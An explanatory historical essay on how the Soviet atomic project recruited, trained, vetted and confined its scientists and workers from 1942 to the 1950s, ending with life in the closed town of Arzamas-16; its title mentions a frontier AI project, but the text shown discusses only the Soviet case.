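# How the Soviet Union staffed its atomic project, and what that implies for a frontier AI project without volunteers

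## The Soviet atomic project and its shortage of specialists

The Soviet atomic project was the state programme that built the Soviet Union's first nuclear weapons. It began in September 1942 with a question to a few physicists, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. It produced an atomic bomb in August 1949 and hydrogen bombs in 1953 and 1955. At the outset the country was short of uranium and of people who knew any nuclear physics. Prospectors eventually found enough uranium, but the shortage of physicists was harder to solve because training one takes years and the government wanted a bomb in two or three.

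### From a wartime laboratory to the hydrogen bomb

On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the State Defence Committee (Stalin's war cabinet) ordered the Academy of Sciences to assess whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Early in 1943 the committee put Igor Kurchatov, a forty-year-old nuclear physicist from Leningrad, in charge and gave him a new institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. The laboratory stayed small. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), it had 74 employees at the end of April 1944, 25 of them scientists. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that even in May 1945 Kurchatov and his superiors wanted only about 400 more people, including support staff.

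The American bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. On 20 August, Stalin signed a decree that set up a new chain of command, and the bomb became known in internal documents as "Problem Number One". Kurchatov's group started an experimental reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. A much larger reactor, built in the Urals to make plutonium, began operating in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Americans were astonished that it came so soon, though it was two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

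On 12 August 1953 the project tested a bomb in which a fission explosion set off thermonuclear fusion. On 22 November 1955 it tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the type on which the later Soviet arsenal was based.

### Who commanded whom

The decree of 20 August 1945 created a Special Committee to take the decisions and a First Chief Directorate to carry them out. Lavrentiy Beria chaired the committee. Since 1938 he had run the NKVD, the ministry that controlled both the political police and the prison camps. (In 1946 the NKVD became the MVD, which kept the police and camps, while the MGB handled state security.) The decree's English text, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), lists nine committee members. Two were scientists, Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa; the others were party leaders, industrial managers and NKVD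 men. Boris Vannikov, until then the minister for munitions, headed the directorate, which ran the project's institutes, mines and factories.

Under the same decree, no organisation or person had "any right whatsoever to interfere" in the Directorate's work, or to demand information about it, without special permission. Other ministries were shut out too. In September 1948 the Special Committee agreed to give the Directorate the site of an unfinished car factory in Novosibirsk, on which the car and tractor ministry had already spent 60 million roubles. According to Артёмов (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта*, an economic history of the project, nobody had told the ministry's leaders that the matter was under discussion.

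Beria's only superior was Stalin, who approved nearly all of the project's decrees. Артёмов thinks that people exaggerate how closely Stalin managed it. The government issued more than 1,000 decrees on the project between September 1945 and August 1949, and no head of government could have examined them all in detail. Stalin let Beria run the project and made the final decisions on strategy himself.

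Security officers worked at every level. Beria directed atomic espionage under a separate article of the decree. Pavel Meshik, a counter-intelligence general, was one of Vannikov's deputies and was responsible for secrecy. The camps supplied construction labour. Each of the main laboratories and plants had an authorised representative, a general or officer of the security services who reported personally to Beria rather than to the director. By Артёмов's account, no other part of the Soviet economy, before or after, combined management and surveillance in this way, although artillery, aircraft and tanks had also had powerful patrons during the war.

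The scientists ran the technical side. Kurchatov was scientific director of the whole project, from uranium enrichment to reactors. Yulii Khariton, who had taken his doctorate at Cambridge, was chief designer of the bomb at KB-11. The government founded this weapons bureau in April 1946 in Sarov, a town later known as Arzamas-16.

### The count of 1945

By 1945 the Soviet Union had 148 people working in nuclear physics, 40 of them at Laboratory No. 2. Another 111 worked in radiochemistry, the chemistry of radioactive substances, which is needed to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. These figures come from *Система подготовки кадров для советского атомного проекта* (Мельникова, 2022), a history of how the project trained its staff. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Sarov weapons centre, counts about 140 nuclear physicists at the end of that year, out of some 340 physicists in the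 main institutes, and just over 100 radiochemists. The two sources may well draw on the same official survey, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Chernyshev compares these numbers with the 1,200 specialists from all over the world who worked on the American bomb. The 1,200 may include people from other fields, so the comparison is loose, but the gap was certainly large.

Officials had neglected the field because most physicists expected no practical use of nuclear energy for another 15 or 20 years. The physicist Kirill Shchelkin, whom Мельникова cites, recalled that the state saw nuclear physics as cut off from life and useless to the government, and did not encourage anyone to take it up. Salaries were very low. In July 1940 three senior academicians warned the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working feverishly on uranium, and asked for a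 large cyclotron (a particle accelerator) and a state uranium reserve. Another institute director, Nikolai Semenov, wrote to urge work on a bomb, but officials practically ignored him. After Germany invaded, the institutes moved east, many scientists joined the army, and Kurchatov went to protect ships from magnetic mines.

The order of September 1942 did not end the shortage. The leadership still doubted that a bomb was worth the investment, and up to 1945 the project retrained only a few dozen people, including some physics students whom the army sent back from the front.

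The specialists the country did have were good. The Radium Institute in Leningrad had built the first cyclotron in Europe. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated in a 1941 paper, which went unpublished because of the war, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, which is the right order of magnitude. Most of the leading figures had trained at one Leningrad institute under the physicist Abram Ioffe, and most were in their thirties or younger. The state therefore depended on a small group of people who had trained together, and it had no one to replace them if they were unwilling.

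### What espionage supplied

Soviet intelligence made up for part of the shortage. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Beria suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. When Kurchatov read it in late 1942, he judged the bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

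Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, provided more important information. He supplied data on the spontaneous fission of plutonium, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Holloway thinks Fuchs also gave a rather detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, whose design the first Soviet bomb followed.

Copying was a deliberate choice. Kapitsa opposed it, arguing that a country that relied on its rivals' work would never catch up with them. Stalin sided with Beria, Vannikov and Kurchatov, who thought that searching for an original route would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely.

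A stolen design still left most of the work undone:

- Uranium. Soviet mines yielded about 2 tonnes in concentrates in 1944 and 7 in 1945, while the experimental reactor alone took some 35 tonnes of the metal. This called for geologists and a very large number of miners, many of them in Eastern Europe.
- Pure materials. The reactors needed hundreds of tonnes of graphite with no more than a few parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Moscow factory responsible at first decided that such purity was unattainable. This was work for chemists and metallurgists.
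- Plutonium. The plant in the Urals had to do on an industrial scale what chemists had done with laboratory traces, an increase that Chernyshev puts at a factor of ten billion. It needed radiochemists, plant engineers and thousands of operators.
- Enriched uranium. Soviet specialists developed their own process for separating the fissile isotope (with German help, by Chernyshev's account) and did not test a bomb that used it until 1951.
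- The bomb. KB-11 set off more than 100 tonnes of explosives to learn how to compress a metal sphere evenly, which took explosives experts, instrument makers and designers.

Chernyshev concludes that intelligence mattered most until 1945 and the country's own work mattered most from 1946 on. He is from the Sarov centre and so has some stake in this conclusion, but the list above mostly supports it. Holloway, who has no such stake, also believes that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the spies, though more slowly.

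Until 1949, the project therefore mainly needed people who could make known technology work, plus a fairly small group of physicists who could check the stolen data and fill its gaps. Few even in that group knew where the answers came from. Kurchatov could not reveal his source, and many of his colleagues assumed that another Soviet team was working on the same problems. Артёмов describes the hydrogen bomb as more a scientific problem than an engineering one, and says Soviet physicists solved it independently. The project had to bring in more scientists for it, and original thinkers became more valuable because there was less to copy.

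### Ordinary Soviet working life

Much that looks peculiar to the atomic project was normal in the Soviet Union of 1945, including the ban on quitting. An edict of 26 June 1940 made it a crime for workers and office employees to leave a job without permission, punishable by two to four months in prison. Arriving more than twenty minutes late counted as absence, and the usual sentence was up to six months of "corrective labour" at the person's own workplace on reduced pay. According to Sokolov's *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, the courts handed down 10.9 million convictions for lateness and absence between 1940 and 1952. In the same period, the courts and military tribunals handed down another 3.9 million for unauthorised leaving, including cases under a harsher wartime law that treated people who left defence plants as deserters and could send them to the camps for five to eight years.

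Many workers evaded the law, though, and managers who needed workers hid absences. Late in the war some 200,000 "labour deserters" were at large, many of them working somewhere else. In 1947 annual turnover reached 64 per cent in construction and 54 per cent in coal mining. Some of those departures must have been legal, but turnover that high is hard to reconcile with a workforce that could not change jobs. Von Geldern notes in *Labor Reforms* that enforcement grew laxer through the post-war years. The government repealed the law on 25 April 1956.

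Graduates had even less choice on paper. Grossman (1977), in *The National Politics of Labor Policy*, traces compulsory placement back to the early 1930s, when the state assigned people leaving universities and technical colleges to particular jobs for a fixed term. From October 1940 the state also drafted boys and girls aged 14 to 17 into vocational schools, and then into four years of work wherever it chose.

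By 1945 a dissatisfied physicist could not go abroad either. In the 1920s and early 1930s Soviet physicists had worked in Cambridge and Copenhagen and published in German journals. George Gamow, a leading theorist, refused to return from a trip to Europe in 1933 and made his career in the United States. The state also owned every Soviet laboratory and university, so a scientist's outside option (the best alternative to the job on offer) was another job with the state.

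Living conditions were so poor that even modest comforts were persuasive. The war had killed 24 to 27 million Soviet people. Drought then cut the 1946 harvest by 16 per cent, and Ellman (2000), in *The 1947 Soviet famine and the entitlement approach to famines*, estimates that 1.0 to 1.5 million people died in the famine that followed. He also finds that the state probably had enough surplus grain to feed everyone who starved. Rationing lasted until December 1947. Housing was cramped before the bombing. In 1940 an average worker at one large Moscow car plant had 4.5 square metres of living space, and only senior officials, top specialists and star workers could expect their own flat. After the war, one woman wrote to the authorities that her husband, an engineer earning 900 roubles a month, could not support a family of three. People could not simply move to where life was better, because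 the internal passport system required official permission to live in cities like Moscow.

A closed city was a guarded town, absent from public maps, that people could enter or leave only with a permit. Closed cities kept employees from leaving, which the 1940 edict had failed to do, and they held families too. Мельникова writes that until about the mid-1950s, young people who lived in the atomic settlements could not leave even to study elsewhere. A sharashka was a prison laboratory in which convicted or interned specialists did research. The security services had used such laboratories before the war, and the atomic project adopted them on a small scale. By Артёмов's estimate, prisoners and prisoners of war never made up more than 5 per cent of the project's scientific and technical staff.

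## Drafting specialists and training graduates

Soviet employees could not legally leave a job without permission, so the atomic project could not fill its posts just by offering better jobs. Someone had to make each recruit's employer release them. Natalia Melnikova, a historian in Yekaterinburg, has used declassified archives to work out how the project did this and where it failed. She covers the scientists, engineers, technicians and workers in the laboratories and plants, but not the soldiers and prisoners on the building sites, who came to the project by other routes.

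### Recruiting by acquaintance, 1942–44

For the first two years Kurchatov and his colleagues mostly recruited by asking for particular people they had worked with before the war. Kurchatov regarded the work as a temporary assignment until February 1943, and official papers called his organisation a "group" rather than a laboratory until that spring. The army was reluctant to give people up permanently. Flerov, who had pressed for uranium research to resume, at first got only six months' release. Others worked part-time or on short contracts.

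To get anyone from another institution, even an engineer or a workman, Kurchatov had to go through Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of government who also ran the chemical industry. Many of Pervukhin's requests were refused as "not possible" because the transfer would hold up other work, which in wartime was probably often true. He then drafted orders for the State Defence Committee, and Vyacheslav Molotov, its deputy chairman, signed them. Each order covered several dozen people, but employers did not always obey. The Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute, an aviation institute, waited half a year for ten skilled workers it needed for an experimental plant to separate uranium isotopes. Pervukhin, Kurchatov and two other physicists complained repeatedly before a special letter from Molotov settled the matter.

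In 1943 the state had as much legal power over those ten workers as it had over anyone it transferred in 1946, but it was unwilling to use that power against its own aircraft and munitions factories. Мельникова attributes this to the leadership's early doubts about the bomb.

Staffing improved only a little when Beria took over supervision in 1944, although his secretariat had by then collected personal files on the scientists and officials involved. The plan for 1945 was to add more than 600 people to Laboratory No. 2, for a total of 855, but documents still listed specialists whom other organisations "did not send". In July 1944 Kurchatov and Pervukhin told Beria that the country would have to start training physicists and radiochemists on a large scale. A decree on training nuclear physicists followed in February 1945, too late to help much before Hiroshima.

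### How a transfer worked after August 1945

The decree of 20 August 1945 made the First Chief Directorate responsible for staffing. Acquaintance still counted, but the Directorate now also used questionnaires that covered both professional record and political reliability. Former NKVD men ran its personnel department, and until 1951 an NKVD general was the deputy head in charge of personnel. A typical transfer went like this:

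1. A laboratory or plant put in an order. For an important post the order named a person. For the rest it gave numbers and trades.
2. The party found the people. According to Артёмов, the secretariat of the party's Central Committee divided the order into quotas for ministries and regional party committees, and whoever recommended a candidate answered personally for the choice. The committees knew so little about the work that they often had to write to Moscow to ask where to send the people they had picked.
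3. The Ministry of State Security checked each candidate's background.
4. The Directorate's personnel officers gave the final approval and assigned the person to a site.

Sometimes the Directorate sent its own recruiters to the regions. A recruiter could act only through the region's first party secretary, who called the local factory directors together and told them to release anyone the recruiter chose. The recruiter then visited each factory and drew up lists that the Directorate could use to staff several sites.

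*Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project* (Artemov and Vodichev, 2023) notes that Stalin himself took part in choosing the chief administrators, the directors of the main plants and the heads of the main scientific fields. It adds that when party and security officials disagreed about a candidate, the project's leaders made the final decision. The article is a review of Мельникова's 2022 book, and Artemov is the same historian as the Артёмов of the economic history.

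For the production workforce, the Directorate took whole graduating classes from vocational schools and kept on nearly all the conscripts who had built a plant and finished their military service. It hired local people for unskilled jobs.

The Directorate had 17,500 people half a year after its foundation. By the mid-1950s the nuclear industry employed more than 700,000, according to a count Artemov and Vodichev take from the book. That count includes builders, so it greatly overstates the number who came through the procedure above. It excludes outside firms that did one-off jobs for the project. In an earlier article Мельникова gives about 600,000 for the period after a new ministry replaced the Directorate in 1953. Elsewhere she puts the workforce at about 0.3 per cent of the Soviet population in the late 1940s and early 1950s, which would be somewhat over half a million people. The figures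 probably differ because they cover different dates and include different groups.

### Managers who hid their best people

A new industry of this size could get experienced staff only from existing industries, and Vannikov himself called the process "robbing industry". Factory managers resisted by hiding their best specialists and offering recruiters the people they wanted to be rid of. They also delayed transfers, or sent part of the quota and hoped nobody would ask for the rest. Regional party committees and ministries wrote to ask for smaller quotas or none.

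The best-documented of these disputes began in November 1946, when the Council of Ministers ordered the Leningrad city authorities to transfer 500 skilled workers from local industry and the city's producer cooperatives to Elektrosila, a factory that built electrical machinery. M. V. Basov, a deputy head of the city's executive committee, wrote to Beria asking him to reconsider. He explained that these enterprises mainly employed garment workers, weavers and shoemakers, who would be useless at Elektrosila without retraining. He also cited a recent government decree that forbade Soviet organisations to take labour from local industry and the cooperatives. He proposed that Elektrosila instead recruit 500 people from among the city's jobless and demobilised residents, and offered the district councils' help in finding them.

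The city also turned to Mikhail Rodionov, the head of government of the Russian republic, who sent Beria a letter making much the same arguments. Beria gave way and let Elektrosila hire 500 unemployed people and train them itself.

Мельникова concludes from this and similar cases that the Directorate could accept a refusal when an employer had weighty reasons and, above all, offered another way to meet the need. Here, Beria still got his 500 workers and gave up only his claim to a particular group, who seem to have been a poor choice anyway. An institute that wanted to keep a radiochemist could hardly offer an untrained ex-soldier as a replacement.

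### People who did not want to go

Артёмов writes that the project's managers could bring in anyone they wanted, and other historians and veterans have said much the same. He gives the example of Efim Slavsky, a deputy minister for non-ferrous metals who later ran the whole nuclear industry. Slavsky learned from one of Vannikov's deputies that the project was about to take him. He did not want to go and told his minister, who rushed to Anastas Mikoyan, the senior leader responsible for the ministry. Mikoyan told them not to worry, since nobody would issue such a decision without asking him. When the decision came out without anyone having asked him, Mikoyan said that no one would go to Stalin now to have it cancelled.

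Slavsky soon treated others the same way. Brokhovich, an engineer who became director of the first reactor plant in the Urals, recalled that Slavsky began by promising him three months' holiday at a time in the Crimea and the Caucasus. When he kept refusing, Slavsky shouted that Brokhovich would work there anyway, under armed escort if necessary. M. V. Gladyshev, later chief engineer of the plutonium-extraction works, asked the party organiser at his Moscow institute to help him stay. The organiser told him that if he refused he would lose his party membership and his job, so Gladyshev gave in and left Moscow.

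Мельникова compared such memoirs with the archives and concluded instead that people could refuse, and that some did. They appealed to their current boss or to the regional party committee, or used personal connections. Some never set out for the site, or pretended to have lost their assignment papers. The outcome depended on how badly the project needed the person, whether someone else could do the job equally well, and how hard the person fought. Those who won without reprisals had complained formally to Stalin, Beria or Georgy Malenkov. Slavsky's story fits this pattern better than it first seems to, because Mikoyan declined to make such a complaint.

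The project's managers also had a selfish reason to let people go. According to Artemov and Vodichev, they believed that volunteers worked harder and better, so they tended to be lenient with evaders who were easy to replace. Artemov and Vodichev report many such cases and say the evaders did not suffer for it. In 2017 Artemov had first published his line about bringing in anyone, but by 2023 he was reporting the opposing evidence with apparent approval.

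The memoirs and the archives are both skewed. The memoirs come from men who objected, were overruled, and did well in the project, while someone who escaped it had little reason to write about it. The archives preserve letters from people bold enough to complain to Stalin, who were surely unusual. Мельникова's article does not give the number of people who tried to refuse or the share who succeeded. Her cases show that the power to draft people had limits, but not that refusing was easy or common.

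Scientists were treated more gently than managers. The project's scientific leaders talked to each person they wanted, promising better living conditions and the best research facilities available. Many agreed at once. Recruiters told some that they could return to their old work in a year or two, but this rarely happened. If persuasion failed and the project could not do without the person, he received a mobilisation order, a binding instruction to transfer. A few eminent physicists, including Kapitsa, still managed to avoid joining or to leave.

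### Secret faculties

The country had very few radiochemists, and a mobilisation order could only move them between institutes. The quickest remedy was to retrain people from neighbouring fields. The Directorate sent engineers and chemists to institutes in Moscow and Leningrad for one to three months, often before they had started work at their own plants. At the Radium Institute in 1947 they studied radioactivity and the chemistry of uranium, neptunium and plutonium, practised separating plutonium in the laboratory, and sat a final exam. The methods were so new that the practical classes doubled as research, with trainees helping to test the processes they would later run. Even the heads of the Directorate, who had engineering backgrounds, attended weekly lectures on nuclear physics at Laboratory No. 2, which they found difficult.

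The project needed universities for a permanent supply of specialists. It used 19 universities and institutes, most of them in Moscow and Leningrad, according to Melnikova. (Another of her articles lists 18, apparently because it leaves out Kiev.) Each set up secret departments or faculties. Kiselev's *Moscow State University physics alumni and the Soviet Atomic Project* (2005) gives Moscow University a key place among them, but in the 1950s the Moscow Mechanical Institute was the largest supplier, producing twice as many specialists for the project as the university did. The project's leaders took up the idea of using this institute six days after the decree of August 1945. It came from Vannikov's old munitions ministry, and all its graduates went to the Directorate. It trained 662 engineer-physicists in its first six years of working for the project. In 1953 it became the Moscow Engineering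 Physics Institute, because applicants doubted that a "mechanical" institute could teach them physics.

Students who entered in 1945 would not have graduated until 1950 or later. The new faculties therefore opened with all their year groups at once, and filled the upper years with the best students from related faculties and other institutes. They transferred some of these students without asking them. Memoirs suggest that money did a lot to help these students accept the move. Their grants were 25 per cent higher than usual, and around 1950 a student in the last two years received about 93 per cent of the average Soviet wage, and sometimes more than the average. Students in the secret faculties were also exempt from military service.

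Others wanted to be there. Kliueva and Mel’nikova (2019), in *Training of specialists for the Soviet atomic industry*, used memoirs and interviews with people who had studied at the two main Moscow institutions between the 1940s and the 1960s. They found that the romantic image of the atomic scientist, the start of the Cold War and a talent for technical subjects had all influenced the students' choice. This account is plausible for ambitious eighteen-year-olds, though people who made a career in the field may remember their motives as better than they were.

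The courses lasted five and a half or six years and combined university physics and mathematics with practical engineering. The teachers included Kurchatov, Zeldovich and the theorist Igor Tamm. The provinces had more trouble finding staff. P. E. Suetin began teaching at the Ural Polytechnic Institute a month after graduating from it, and he and his colleagues had to put together the main course on isotope separation from the little literature available. He recalled that their students asked many questions the teachers could not answer. The work was hard even for the students with the best marks. At Moscow University's physical-technical faculty, which opened in 1946, only 40 per cent of the first intake graduated.

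The system produced about ten graduates in 1945 and more than 2,700 in total by 1951, and its annual output nearly doubled between 1950 and 1956. Just over half of the 2,700 were physicists of various kinds, and a third were chemists. In the Directorate's first five years, the number of nuclear physicists in the country doubled and the number of radiochemists grew by half. If those increases are measured from the 1945 count, the country had only about 300 nuclear physicists and 170 radiochemists in 1945. Most of the new graduates must have been other kinds of specialists, which fits a project whose main work by then was running factories.

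In 1946 and 1947 the Ministry of Higher Education missed its targets for physicists and radiochemists by 55 per cent. The Directorate got 83 per cent of the nuclear physics graduates it needed in those two years and 62.5 per cent of the radiochemists, but only 6 per cent of the specialists in automation and remote control. One reason, which Мельникова found in the project's papers, was that the ministry had been sending some of the project's graduates to other employers without telling the Directorate, until Beria pressured it to stop.

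The growth drew young scientists away from other research. The Academy of Sciences complained that the Directorate took the best graduates, and in some years the state plan allocated the Academy no young physicists or mathematicians. In the early 1950s, people the Directorate had selected made up as much as 87.5 per cent of a year's new postgraduates at the Academy's institutes.

Nobody asked Soviet graduates where they wanted to work, and secrecy made the atomic placements stranger still. When Evgeny Avrorin, later the scientific head of the second Soviet weapons laboratory, finished at Moscow University, he was told to place himself "at the disposal of Comrade Khmelevtsev". Khmelevtsev handled personnel for KB-11, the weapons bureau in Sarov, and Avrorin was sent there. As Артёмов notes, the bureau gave newcomers serious work at once, and within a year Avrorin had a promotion and a state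 decoration.

### Schools in towns that nobody could leave

The plants also needed technicians and skilled workers. By 1951 they had taken in 1,600 technicians and about 7,000 workers straight from vocational and technical schools. In the late 1940s up to 60 per cent of the young workers had not finished secondary school, so the plants had to set up evening classes for them. From 1948 the project opened its own technical schools, most of them inside the closed settlements, and by the early 1950s these were admitting about 1,000 students a year.

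New settlements had few teenagers, so recruiters looked for students elsewhere. In 1949 the school at what is now Ozersk, the plutonium town in the Urals, enrolled 400 young people from Gorky, Kostroma, Penza and other distant towns. To fill the places, recruiters often told applicants they could study any subject they liked. The students learned what the school actually taught only after arriving in a town they could not freely leave. Some refused to study and demanded to go home. According to Мельникова, the most persistent got themselves sent home by writing to Stalin or Beria.

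These students got out the same way as the specialists who refused a transfer, although the students were not important. This is hard to reconcile with a remark in Мельникова's article on recruitment that the leadership considered the reluctance of senior candidates but not of ordinary staff. Perhaps an unwilling student was not worth keeping. The students who did not write letters presumably stayed. The schools stopped recruiting in distant towns once enough local children had grown up to fill them.

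Confinement also hindered postgraduate training. In 1950 the Special Committee allowed people to study for a higher degree without leaving the closed sites, and some 400 applied in the first year. KB-11 took the first twelve. But candidates were busy with their main jobs, their subjects were secret, and they could not easily travel to defend a dissertation. Of 116 postgraduates due to finish across the Directorate between 1949 and 1953, only half did. In 1954 the new ministry obtained the right to award degrees within its own organisations.

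By the mid-1950s most new staff came from the project's own schools and faculties, and public appeals to young people had replaced the drafts from other industries. Artemov and Vodichev call these appeals another kind of mobilisation, one that relied on enthusiasm instead of orders.

### Who failed the security check, and who got an exemption

The security check excluded many of the people the project had worked to find. Secret faculties turned away applicants whose relatives lived abroad or had a criminal conviction, and applicants who had lived near the frontier or under German occupation. Tens of millions of Soviet citizens had lived under the occupation. In some years up to a quarter of the graduates were rejected because of their biography or health, after the state had spent five or six years teaching them. They included physicists and chemists, whom the Directorate was short of.

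Jewish students suffered most visibly. From the late 1940s the Soviet leadership ran a campaign against "rootless cosmopolitans", a phrase that mainly meant Jews, and many personnel and security officers treated Jewish descent as a sign of disloyalty. Мельникова found that the Jewish share of graduates from the two physics faculties at Moscow University fell from 44 per cent in 1946 to 9.5 per cent in 1948 and 6.7 per cent in 1949. The war may have changed who enrolled, but officials were also removing Jewish students late in their studies, however able they were. Discrimination at admission in the late 1940s cannot explain the drop, because these graduates had enrolled several years earlier.

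By the early 1950s, students in the country's secret faculties were 85 per cent Russian and 7 per cent Jewish. About 85 per cent belonged to the Communist Party or its youth league, and 72 per cent were men, although the share of women in Soviet higher education was rising. Women made up as much as a third of the staff at the main enterprises, but none sat on the project's governing bodies or ran an institute or major plant.

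The rules were much looser for people who had already proved their worth. If the project needed a particular specialist, its leaders overlooked Jewish descent, arrested relatives, relatives abroad, the lack of a party card and even a criminal record. Party membership mattered for the heads of enterprises, but Мельникова finds that neither it nor social origin mattered much for scientists. Artemov and Vodichev agree with her that this pragmatism was key to the project's success.

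That is fair for the senior staff, but the student figures don't fit it well. Мельникова herself writes that with students, who were seen as the future of the system, ideology outweighed the need for recruits. Senior candidates were probably treated differently because they had someone powerful to speak up for them. Kurchatov or Khariton could tell Beria that the bomb would be late without a certain physicist, and Beria would listen. Nobody could say that about a twenty-year-old who had not yet done any research, and no one would blame the officer who rejected him.

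## Arzamas-16: privilege and confinement in the weapons laboratory

Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, would have failed the security check that kept so many students out of the project. He was Jewish and his mother lived in Palestine. The Soviet authorities had expelled his father, who settled in one of the Baltic states. After annexing those states in 1940, they arrested him and sent him to the camps. Khariton nevertheless led the scientific work of the weapons laboratory, KB-11, for 46 years. Hargittai, in *Tale of two laboratories*, calls his life there a "golden cage". He had a private railway car and the highest state decorations, but he lived in a town that hardly anyone could enter or leave. The people who worked for him were confined in the same way, with fewer privileges.

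### The choice of Sarov

KB-11 could not work in Moscow because it had to set off large explosive charges in secret. After the war Khariton, Kurchatov and General Pavel Zernov, who became the bureau's director, looked for somewhere more remote. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), they chose Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow that had grown up around a monastery. The surrounding forest made the town easy to guard, and it had a munitions factory left over from the war. It was also close enough to Moscow for the project's leaders to travel back and forth, which seems to have mattered more than safety from bombers. Most of the early atomic towns were in the Urals or further east, and Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* treats Sarov as an exception.

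The state had locked people up at Sarov before. Russian Life's *Sarov* (2020) recounts that the state closed the monastery in 1927 and turned it into a labour colony, first for children and later for adults.

Zernov handled building and supply, while Khariton looked for physicists, often among people he already knew. One of the first was Lev Altshuler, a Moscow physicist in his early thirties. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lev V. Altshuler*, he was an army aircraft mechanic when the Academy of Sciences recalled him, and he met Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich there. He also had the right speciality. His early papers, some written with his friend Veniamin Tsukerman, appear in *Экстремальные состояния Льва Альтшулера* (2011), a volume of his writings, colleagues' memoirs and declassified documents. Several are about taking X-ray pictures of very fast processes.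 The designers needed to see what happened inside a piece of metal in the few millionths of a second while explosives compressed it, and few people in the country knew how.

Altshuler seems to have needed little persuading. *Soviet Atomic Project and FIAN* (2022), by his son Boris, describes a walk Altshuler took through Moscow in the summer of 1946 with a friend who had commanded artillery in the war. The friend looked at the people out in the sunshine and said he could see them turning into shadows, like the people vaporised by an atomic explosion. Altshuler wrote that for anyone who understood what was coming, building a Soviet bomb quickly had become a "categorical imperative". He was writing long afterwards, but Hargittai also thinks that nearly all the scientists were committed to the work, at least at first. They had just come through a war for their country's survival, and another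 transfer under orders was not unusual.

They probably did not know how long it would last. Altshuler stayed at Sarov for more than twenty years.

### Pay, food and housing

A leading scientist could earn far more than an ordinary person. Andrei Sakharov, the theorist who proposed the design of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, had an enormous salary by the standards of the time, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. In August 1969 he gave away all his savings, 139,000 roubles, which the sakharov.space biography equates to more than a hundred years of an ordinary person's earnings.

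Sakharov had worked at KB-11 for about 19 years, so he must have saved an average of roughly five times an ordinary annual wage each year. This figure is only a rough guide to his salary, because it includes large cash prizes and leaves out whatever he spent. He explained that he and his wife spent little because they almost never left the town and hardly spoke to anyone, even relatives. Beyond a certain point, then, higher pay was not worth much to the people who got it.

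Most employees got nothing like this. Gateway to Russia puts the pay supplement for workers in closed towns at 15 to 20 per cent. On an engineer's salary of 900 roubles a month, that was at most 180 roubles, which would have helped but hardly made up for losing the right to travel.

The food and goods in the shops probably mattered more than the supplement in a country that had just been through a famine. Closed towns received food without interruption. Altshuler said that leading researchers had very large salaries, that their families wanted for nothing and that the supply of food and goods was "quite different" from elsewhere. He was a leading researcher himself, so he was describing the top of the scale, but technicians' families had access to the food too.

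Housing followed rank more closely. Sakharov, his wife and their children had half of a well-appointed cottage, when most Soviet families could not expect even a flat of their own. Gateway to Russia also mentions less crime than in the rest of the country and better health care, which the authorities provided because of the danger of radiation sickness. The museum's history adds that residents did not have to do military service. Children went to school inside the fence, and the town had a theatre, where Khariton never missed a premiere.

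Living in a closed city did not guarantee such comfort. The museum describes poor housing and heavy drinking in the plutonium town in the Urals, where conditions improved only after Stalin's death. The villages around Sarov were desperately poor. KB-11's scientists lived well because the state spent much more on people it could not easily replace.

For physicists, the laboratory was part of the reward. Spiering (1993) writes in *Vorwort zu Wladimir Gubarev „Arsamas-16“*, a preface to a book of interviews with Sarov scientists, that these scientists had far better working conditions than their civilian colleagues. In 1947, an experimental physicist outside the project might wait months for an instrument or never get it, while at KB-11 an instrument for the bomb took priority over almost anything else in the economy.

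### Passes, letters and cover stories

The town closed in stages. The government founded KB-11 in April 1946. In July, before research there had begun, Pavel Meshik, the general responsible for the project's secrecy, wrote to Zernov about limiting official and personal trips out of the site. An internal order tightened the rules again in December. By 1948 guards and barbed wire had cut the town off completely.

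Gateway to Russia describes how the rules worked in the early closed towns, and those at Sarov were probably much the same. The authorities took away specialists' passports and allowed people out only in exceptional circumstances:

- the death of a close relative
- urgent or specialised medical treatment
- a natural disaster.

The applicant had to produce documents proving the need, state the route and sign a pledge of secrecy. Officials then supplied a cover story to use beyond the checkpoint. The list of accepted reasons did not include holidays or visiting parents simply because they were old. The rules became looser from 1954.

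Senior people travelled more, since the project needed them in Moscow and at the plants. Khariton knew the most secrets and also had the most freedom to move. He had his own railway car, though bodyguards travelled with him.

Families suffered under rules that the scientists could at least understand. Roman Svanidze, an actor in Sarov, told Russian Life a story he had heard from a mathematics teacher. The project had sent her husband to the town when residents could not even send a letter. She heard nothing from him and nearly divorced him. When the authorities relaxed the rules slightly, he told her where he was, and she joined him. The story is second-hand and undated, but it fits Sakharov's remark about hardly speaking to relatives.

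Wives and children who moved to the town came under the same restrictions. Having their families there made the arrangement more bearable for the staff, but it also made leaving harder to imagine, because anyone who left would have deprived the whole family of its home and food supply. The lying continued after Stalin's death. Nadezhda Kutepova, who grew up in the plutonium town in the 1970s and 1980s, recalled that whenever she went to stay with her grandmother, her parents told her never to say where she came from. If anyone asked, she was to stop talking and leave.

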